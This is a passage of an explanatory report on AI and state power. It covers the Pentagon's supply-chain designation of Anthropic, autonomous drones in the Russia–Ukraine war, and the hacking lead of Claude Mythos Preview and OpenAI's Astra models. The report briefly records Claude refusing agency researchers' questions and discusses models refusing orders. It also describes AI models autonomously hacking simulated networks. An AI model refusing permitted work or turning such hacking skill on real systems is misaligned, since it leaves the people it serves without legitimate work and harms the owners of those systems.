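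The government's main argument was that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Another firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

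Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that Congress had written the law to deal with hostile foreign suppliers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations in August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

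The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that the order came from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that law also required malicious intent.

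On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep enforcing the designation that the appeals court upheld.

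Both sides have a reasonable worry about power. If a company can veto military operations, executives whom nobody elected hold part of the state's power. But a government that can punish any company for refusing its terms weakens one of the few checks left when machines replace soldiers and officials. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write a ban on helping with coups into their models' rules and their government contracts. A model that followed such a ban would sometimes have to refuse an order, as the Pentagon fears.

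Anthropic's refusal has probably limited the government only a little, since the Pentagon can buy models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the armed forces lost access to one of the best American models, at least for a time. A Chinese analyst who judged American military power by America's best AI would have overestimated what the Pentagon could use.

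## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Fully autonomous weapons were one of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Russia and Ukraine have probably come closer than anyone else to using them on a large scale. Since Russia invaded in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on small, cheap drones, and software now does part of the flying. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which can cost as little as $350. It is usually a quadcopter carrying explosives, and a pilot wearing video goggles flies it into the target.

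### Millions of drones a year

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, puts the 2026 figure at 8 to 9 million in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia planned to make 7.3 million, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. Other reports give much lower numbers. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, says Ukraine planned at least 3 million and Russia 3.5 million. On either set of figures, the two countries' production is roughly similar.

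Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses to drones. In July 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry put drones' share of all strikes at around 90 percent (Hodunova 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just left office as defence minister, put it at 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Drones' share of strikes can differ from their share of casualties because many strikes hit equipment and injure nobody.

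Few people foresaw how important drones would become in the war. Early assessments treated them as a passing or supplementary weapon, Molloy writes. When an instructor suggested in 2023 that soldiers could ram enemy drones with their own, the soldiers thought it was impossible. By early 2026 Ukraine was supplying its forces with 1,500 interceptor drones a day.

### What software flies and what people decide

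Armies want drones that can fly themselves mainly because of jamming. A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A pilot attacking this equipment therefore loses control of the drone in the last few seconds of its flight, when steering matters most.

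A function called target lock gets around this. The pilot flies to within a kilometre or two of a tank and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that part of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses 300 metres in 18 seconds, so the software has to steer without the pilot only briefly. One widely used Ukrainian module can follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. It also has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction, so a drone that meets jamming on the way can keep flying until it leaves the jammed area.

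The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that models trained for one predictable task, such as homing in on a target or navigating without GPS, need little memory or processing power. Some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026). Others recognise vehicles and soldiers from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

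| Function | What software could do by late 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without GPS | Follow a route by matching the ground to stored maps | Planned the route |
| Final approach | Steer into a marked target after losing the link | Usually chose the target |
| Target recognition | Pick out vehicles and soldiers, and in some Russian designs attack them unaided | Approved the attack in most systems |
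| Coordinating several drones | Fly together in experiments | Flew most drones one at a time |

The Russian designs in the table are fully autonomous weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, though it is not clear whether they chose their own targets. Kryzhanivska also cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using daytime attacks on the city to calibrate its guidance software, and checking the results in videos that residents post online.

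Ukraine has been more cautious, at least in its public statements. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August that people still largely controlled the systems in the field. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could turn it against Ukrainian troops or civilians.

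### How much automated guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS estimates that automated guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with officials and drone makers, and the makers had a commercial interest in high figures. The gain is also smaller for the best pilots, who already hit 30–50 percent of the time by hand. The software would only about double their hit rate.

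In April 2026 Ukraine's drone forces reported nearly 357,000 missions and 160,700 verified targets struck, or 45 hits per 100 missions. This is not a reliable hit rate for guided drones, because some of the missions may have been reconnaissance and the totals do not separate guided drones from the rest.

Automated guidance probably helps ordinary soldiers most. Learning to fly an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice, but soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

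### Jamming, cable and onboard guidance

In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz, which made them fairly easy to jam. By 2025 drone makers were using frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and many had switched to digital links that hop between frequencies. Neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

Russia also found a way to control drones without radio. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov documented a Russian FPV that trailed a fibre-optic cable, thinner than fishing line, back to its pilot. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. The drone can also fly into cellars and tunnels, where a radio link would fail. But the spool is heavy, and in woods the pilot has to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging, which gives soldiers with shotguns a better chance of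 shooting the drone down.

Ukrainians copied the design within a week. One Ukrainian company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000, too much for a single-use weapon. Russia's advantage was that it had more of these drones. From August 2024 it used them heavily against the Ukrainian force that had crossed into Russia's Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* says they helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025 and had caught up with Russia in fibre-optic drones by the middle of that year.

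Ukrainian soldiers had meanwhile noticed that the cables glint in the sun. In February 2025 a drone team followed some to a Russian hideout and bombed it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine found a way to beat Russia’s unjammable drones* (2025) reports that by May, so many old cables covered the busiest battlefields that soldiers could rarely tell which ones led to a pilot.

The price of fibre-optic cable then rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre in early 2026, partly because companies building AI data centres were buying it too. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive* (2026) says the cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost nearly $1,000, almost three times as much as a cheap radio-controlled drone. Most of the cable comes from China. Russia became more dependent on Chinese supplies after Ukraine struck Russia's only fibre plant in spring 2025,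 according to EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*.

Reports disagree about which side the price rise hurt more. UA.News says Russia has the advantage because it buys centrally and in bulk. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) argues that Russia suffers more because it relies more on cable. It also stresses a Ukrainian advantage that has little to do with AI. Ukraine can control drones through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which are very hard to jam, while Russian forces have lost access to Starlink and have no comparable system.

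Onboard guidance gives a drone much of the cable's protection without its cost or weight. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with onboard guidance, about 0.5 percent of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones had target lock.

Once a drone has locked on to its target, jamming its control link no longer helps, so the remaining defences are mostly physical. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* describes Russian vehicles and positions covered with netting and spaced bars. In May 2026, Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* described a Ukrainian gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself but fires only when a soldier presses a button. The turret also works against drones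 controlled through fibre-optic cables.

| Advantage | When it worked | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian lead in fibre-optic drones | From August 2024 | Ukraine fielded its own in quantity by mid-2025 | About 10 months |
| Following cables to the pilot | From February 2025 | Too many old cables by May 2025 | About 3 months |
| High hit rate of American GMLRS guided rockets | 2022, nearly 70 percent | Russian air defences adapted, cutting it to about 30 percent in 2023–24 | About a year |

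Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a RUSI study that gives the Ukrainian armed forces' figures for GMLRS rockets. By 2025 the rockets' hit rate was often about 8 percent. GMLRS is a sophisticated weapon from the world's richest military power, but it became less effective about as quickly as drones guided by fibre-optic cable.

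### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia, where long-range bombers stood in the open. Its agents had hidden 117 small drones in trucks, and drivers took them close to the runways. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters at the time that the drones hit up to 20, of which about ten were beyond repair. Even the lower figure is serious, because some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons and Russia no longer builds the models that Ukraine hit.

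AI had a supporting role. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. According to Ukraine, when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them flying along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they detected a target. This may have saved some attacks from failing. But the hardest part was getting the trucks across Russia without anyone finding the drones, and people did that over more than a year.

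With fully autonomous drones, Ukraine would not have needed 117 pilots or a working phone network, and could have tried to attack many more bases at once. It would still have reached only the bombers, the most exposed part of Russia's nuclear force. The attack did not damage Russia's missile submarines or mobile launchers, so Russia kept its second-strike capability. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although an attack on its nuclear bombers could easily have looked like the start of a larger attack.

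Repeating the attack would be difficult. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the method had very low stealth, because once it was used, Russia knew to search trucks. Russia has also been hardening its air bases.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force's weapons must be to make up for its size. Suppose Blue has *B* weapons, each destroying *b* enemy weapons an hour, and Red has *R* weapons, each destroying *r*. Blue loses *rR* weapons an hour, which is a share *rR*/*B* of its force. Red loses a share *bB*/*R*. They break even when the shares are equal, which means

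*bB*² = *rR*².

If Red has three times as many weapons as Blue, Blue's must each be nine times as effective to match them. Red fires three times as many shots, and each of its hits destroys three times as large a share of the enemy force, so its advantage is ninefold.

If Red had 3,000 weapons and Blue had 1,000 equally good ones, Red would destroy all of Blue's and have about 2,830 left. If better software made Blue's weapons four times as effective, Red would still win, with about 2,240 left.

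The law assumes that every weapon can fire at any surviving enemy and then move on to another. If weapons meet in duels, one pair at a time, a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as effective. The same is true if both sides fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, because a larger force then gives its opponent more targets to hit. The law also leaves out reinforcements, terrain and the possibility that one side gives up.

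The square law fits FPVs badly because each destroys itself in its first attack and most are aimed at soldiers and vehicles, not at other drones. The number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the hit rate. A country with a million drones that hit 75 percent of the time would get 750,000 hits, while a rival with three million that hit 15 percent of the time would get 450,000. If CSIS's estimate is right, better software could make up for a rival's much larger production.

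The gain from better guidance is limited because no drone can hit more than 100 percent of the time. Raising the hit rate from 15 percent to 100 percent would multiply hits per drone by 6.7. That could offset a rival's 6.7-fold advantage in single-use drones, but only about a 2.6-fold advantage under the square law. Software can help in other ways, such as finding better targets, but the rival can improve its software too. CSIS found that opponents copy drone hardware within weeks and that encryption slows the copying of software. If the rival reached a 50 percent hit rate by itself, a drone that never missed would hit only twice as often.

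The contest between drone pilots is closer to the kind of fighting Lanchester modelled. Pilots can survive an attack and fly again, and each side hunts the other's pilots. Ukraine said it suppressed more than 7,700 Russian pilot positions in April 2026. As the square law predicts, a side with fewer pilots could both inflict fewer losses and lose a larger share of its own pilots. Pilots try to hide, though, which weakens this effect.

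### American and Chinese factories

The United States would start far behind China in numbers. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said that the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He put Russian and Ukrainian output at about four million each, and thought China could probably make more than twice as many. If China made eight million a year, it would have 160 drones for every one the Army was buying, or eight for every one if the Army bought a million. Perfect guidance could not offset even the eight-to-one gap if American drones started at a 15 percent hit rate, because it would increase their hits less than sevenfold.

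American programmes have been slow. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later announced a plan to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Ukraine was already using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

China could also reduce its rivals' drone output. Molloy reports that drone makers depend almost entirely on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors, and China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre. It has already restricted sales of key drone parts to Ukraine. In a war with the United States, it would presumably cut off American factories and any allies supplying them. China's army is reportedly adopting fibre-optic FPVs, and the country showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a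 parade in Beijing in September 2025.

Still, China's capacity to mass-produce drones would matter less in a war over Taiwan than production totals suggest. A typical fibre-optic FPV drone had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Most of the drones that Chinese factories could make by the million would therefore be useless until troops had landed.

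American drones would also not need to match China's numbers, because they would be attacking ships rather than Chinese drones. Militarnyi reports that about 10 percent of Ukrainian strike drones reach heavily defended targets. At that rate, 10,000 American drones with enough range would score about 1,000 hits, which could do great damage to an invasion fleet if the warheads were large enough. Such drones are much harder to make than FPVs, but the United States would need far fewer of them.

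### Whether autonomy at scale could be decisive

A shortage of pilots limits both armies, and autonomy could remove it. Over four months, Russia recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone pilots, a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent. When Russia enlarged Rubicon, its best drone unit, it had to accept weaker recruits. An autonomous force could also launch a year's production of drones in one morning, if it had enough launch sites.

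An attack that large might overwhelm any defence. Suppose a defender can engage 1,000 drones in a night and stops 92 percent of them. If 1,000 attack, 80 get through. If 3,000 attack, the defender still stops only 920, so 2,080 get through, 26 times as many.

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities are a partial test of this idea. Its long-range Shahed drones usually fly to fixed targets without a pilot. In January 2026 Russia was making 404 a day and planned to use up to 1,000 a day, according to Lanchukovska's *Russia plans to increase production to use up to 1000 drones*. These attacks have badly damaged Ukraine's power supply, but in May 2026 Ukraine was still shooting down 92 percent of the drones. Ukraine's interceptors cost $1,000 to $5,000 each, while a Shahed costs about $35,000. In the example above, another 2,000 interceptors would cost at most $10 million, against $70 million for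 the 2,000 extra attackers. The defender would also need more radars and crews, and some interceptors would miss, but it could afford to waste many of them.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia has responded by adding faster, jet-powered drones to its attacks. A human pilot has less time to intercept these, so Ukraine may need autonomous interceptors. Ukrainian manufacturers were working on them in 2026 but had not yet succeeded. If attackers gained autonomous drones first, they could be superior for a short period, which would be most dangerous for a country without years of experience shooting down drones.

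Drones already get through easily where defences are thin. Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели* (2026) reports that 86 percent of Ukrainian mid-range drones reach their targets, compared with Militarnyi's figure of 10 percent for heavily defended targets. In the first half of 2026 Ukraine also put a third or more of Russia's oil-refining capacity out of action and repeatedly hit Moscow, but Russia was still fighting in December.

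On the front line, drones have mainly helped the defender. Ukraine has created a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which its drones can systematically attack Russian troops and vehicles. Firsov says Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 soldiers and now sends two to four at a time. By Ukraine's count, more than 35,000 Russian soldiers died or suffered serious wounds in April 2026, when Russia gained 141 square kilometres. That is about 250 soldiers for each square kilometre, and the losses would be very heavy even if the count is much too high.

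Drones have been much less useful for taking territory back, since they cannot occupy a trench. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, argues that Ukraine relied on drones to make up for missing infantry, which left gaps that small Russian groups could slip through. Russia also copied Ukrainian drone tactics, which reduced their value. Ground robots may eventually fill some of the gaps left by missing infantry. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked a Russian position near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots, all of which people controlled remotely. By the spring of 2026, ground robots carried over 60 percent of Ukrainian frontline supplies.

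A lead in AI could matter more in this kind of war than in one fought with weapons that take a decade to build. Major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks, so a country a year ahead in software could redesign its drones about nine to thirteen times before its rival matched its current software. If AI did the redesigning, each redesign might take days. The rival would still capture wreckage, copy what it could and put up more anti-drone nets. To stay ahead, the leader would have to retool its factories as quickly as it updated its software, and for now it would probably have to buy the drones' motors from China.

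## Claude Mythos Preview: how long a lead in hacking lasted

Russia led Ukraine in fibre-optic drones for about ten months. A lead in software can be shorter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was better at breaking into computers than anything its competitors had shown. By July, OpenAI had roughly caught up, and a Chinese model that anyone could download had partly caught up.

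### Two months of restricted access

To break into a computer, a hacker usually needs a flaw in its software and an exploit, a way of using the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

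Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. On 7 April it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, let them find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and warned that other developers would soon have such models.

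On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It also released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than the Preview. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that the US government halted access to Fable and Mythos later in June, and that access resumed in July with the government involved.

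### How large the jump was

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Competitors were also ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same spring, was ahead by about three months, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was about four months of progress at the trend's rate.

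Most of these tests measure how well a model writes exploits. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but Glasswing had just paid for an enormous amount of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

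Epoch AI thinks the model improved on finding flaws mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That saves defenders a lot of work. The jump in its ability to write exploits matters more to attackers, because they need a working exploit to use a flaw, while defenders can often repair it without one.

### The lead over each rival

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release, has a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network is small and weakly defended. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

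A stronger version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests in May, although GPT-5.5 had seemed to catch up almost at once. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4 percent of the hardest individual hacking tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. But Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the stronger version AISI tested in May completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no other model had managed.

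| Rival | Test | Rival's result | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | AISI's hardest individual tasks | 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, apparently the unfinished version | 23 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The Last Ones | Ahead of Mythos 5 | About 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks | 59%, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
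| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | The Last Ones | Completed once in ten attempts | About 3½ months, for a partial match |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models | Still far behind in late July |

Three months is probably the fairest estimate of the lead over OpenAI. The 23-day figure seems to be based on the wrong version of Mythos Preview. The five-month figure is too long, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 27 percent on CyScenarioBench, only about two points below Mythos Preview. That score comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the security company that built the test.

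Public announcement and release dates can make a lead look longer or shorter than it was. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI also tests models privately before it releases them. A foreign government that watched only public releases would have learned of Anthropic's lead late and could not have known how close OpenAI was.

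Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July AISI compared open-weight models with those that companies keep on their own computers. China's GLM-5.2, from June, did as well on individual hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it only matched a model from the previous November, a lag of seven months. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

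If the newer lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 was not that equivalent. It did not take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the same test by September.

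### The Astra models and a hardened network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a US security company. The network represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier tests, the designers did not plant a way in. The task was to gain administrative control of the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours and cost less than $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help and did original security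 research during the runs, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others:

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than for a member of the public using the models |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than attacking a company with a good security team |
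| One Windows protection was off, and the software updates dated from before September | Easier than attacking a fully updated network |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, though no login credentials | Easier than starting from outside |
| The network had no real users and no forgotten old equipment | Probably harder than attacking many real companies |
| The models had no human guidance | Harder than for a skilled hacker working with the model |

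The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That seems right about the models' skill, but the setup error makes it less clear whether they could have broken into this network from outside.

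A lead of a few months can determine whether an attack works. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months later and always succeeded on a network where Sol always failed. This may be partly because a long attack depends on many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and the attacker gets one try at each, a model with a 90 percent chance of success at each step will complete the attack about 3 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance, it will complete the attack about half the time. Real models can retry, but a modest gain in reliability can still make a large difference.

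AISI repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, as did the American analysts who expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months ahead of another can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

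### Repairing flaws first and breaking in first

Early access helps defenders because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. Glasswing's partners write software that much of the world uses, so when Microsoft or the developers of Linux repair a flaw, they protect users in Moscow and Beijing as well as in Washington. An American spy agency that had been using the same flaw could no longer do so. Anthropic therefore used part of its lead in a way that made rivals of the United States safer too.

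The benefit was uneven. All eleven of the large partners are American, and Russian or Chinese programs that few people use elsewhere probably received no such check. If the United States had kept Mythos Preview only for its own spies, both those programs and widely used ones would have been good targets.

A repair also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can study an update to learn what it fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A model that writes exploits quickly leaves less time to install the update, which is why the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. It also tells them to disconnect old systems that they can't update. A forgotten web server is easier to disconnect than the computers that control a power station's turbines.

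An attacker who gets the model early could stay inside its victims' networks after the lead ends. Repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it and found other ways to stay. Suppose a state breaks into 1,000 foreign networks during a three-month lead, and the victims then find and expel it from 5 percent of the remaining networks each month. A year after the lead ends, it will still be inside about 540 of them. If better monitoring raises the monthly rate to 20 percent, that number falls to about 70. How long the advantage lasts would then depend mostly on how well the victims search their own networks, and very little on when they get an equally good model.

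A software flaw saved for a future war becomes less useful as defenders improve, as would a secret way to break RSA, so its owner has a reason to use it early. The owner's rivals could therefore suffer more break-ins in peacetime than if AI had not improved.

### Whether the lead gave any state power

None of the test results shows that any state gained power over another. The lead belonged to a company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon had shut out of its contracts a month earlier. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It also called such abilities a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

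Good evidence of such power would show that an American agency had used Mythos Preview to enter an important foreign system it could not enter before. It would also show that the foreign government then did something it would otherwise have refused to do, such as withdrawing troops or accepting worse terms in a negotiation. As with codebreaking, threats would be a poor way to win such concessions, because they would prompt the victim to look for intruders. A weaker sign would be a rival suddenly replacing whole networks or moving sensitive work onto paper. The lack of public evidence proves little this early, since the full story of Crypto AG came out 50 years after the CIA bought it.

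The clearest public effects so far have come from hacking tools spreading to many attackers. In late November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and some were still down a week later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that regular benefit payments continued and that the government had not said who was responsible. AI-assisted attacks have also targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission.

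Britain had as much warning as almost any country, because AISI often tests leading models before their release, but this did not prevent the attack on its own ministry. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary hackers could not do. The attacks were, however, faster, cheaper and more persistent. A country can be among the first to know about a new hacking ability and still suffer attacks from the many others who have older ones.

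### How followers catch up

Hacking ability is hard to keep to one company because it comes largely from general skill. AISI sees it as a by-product of models getting better at programming and at working alone, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A competitor can therefore improve its model's hacking by making it better at programming, without discovering any secret method of Anthropic's. Published research on training such models helps every competitor, and the announcement of Mythos Preview showed them how much was possible.

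A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and tasks and training its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported.

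Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distilling their models to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one of several factors. The American government, which wants support for tighter controls, has a motive to stress copying, and Chinese companies have a motive to play it down.

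The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, because a follower can't copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give. Besides stopping criminals from misusing a model, safeguards may therefore keep its most dangerous skills out of models trained on its answers. Restricting access does this more thoroughly. Moonshot could hardly have sent millions of questions to Mythos Preview while only Glasswing's partners could use it.

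Theft would be faster than distillation, since a thief who copied the trained model would have all its skills at once. An open-weight release spreads a model more widely than theft, and nobody can take it back. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so any state or criminal group can use them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models may match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027. If the recent lag of four to seven months holds, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, between January and April 2027.

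Secrecy prolongs a lead, but it also keeps useful tools from defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen a compromise between secrecy and open access. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, above the "High" rating of its earlier models. The public version has safeguards that the version AISI tested did not. Giving access to more trusted users helps to repair more software, but it also gives spies more places to steal from.

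### The gap in chips

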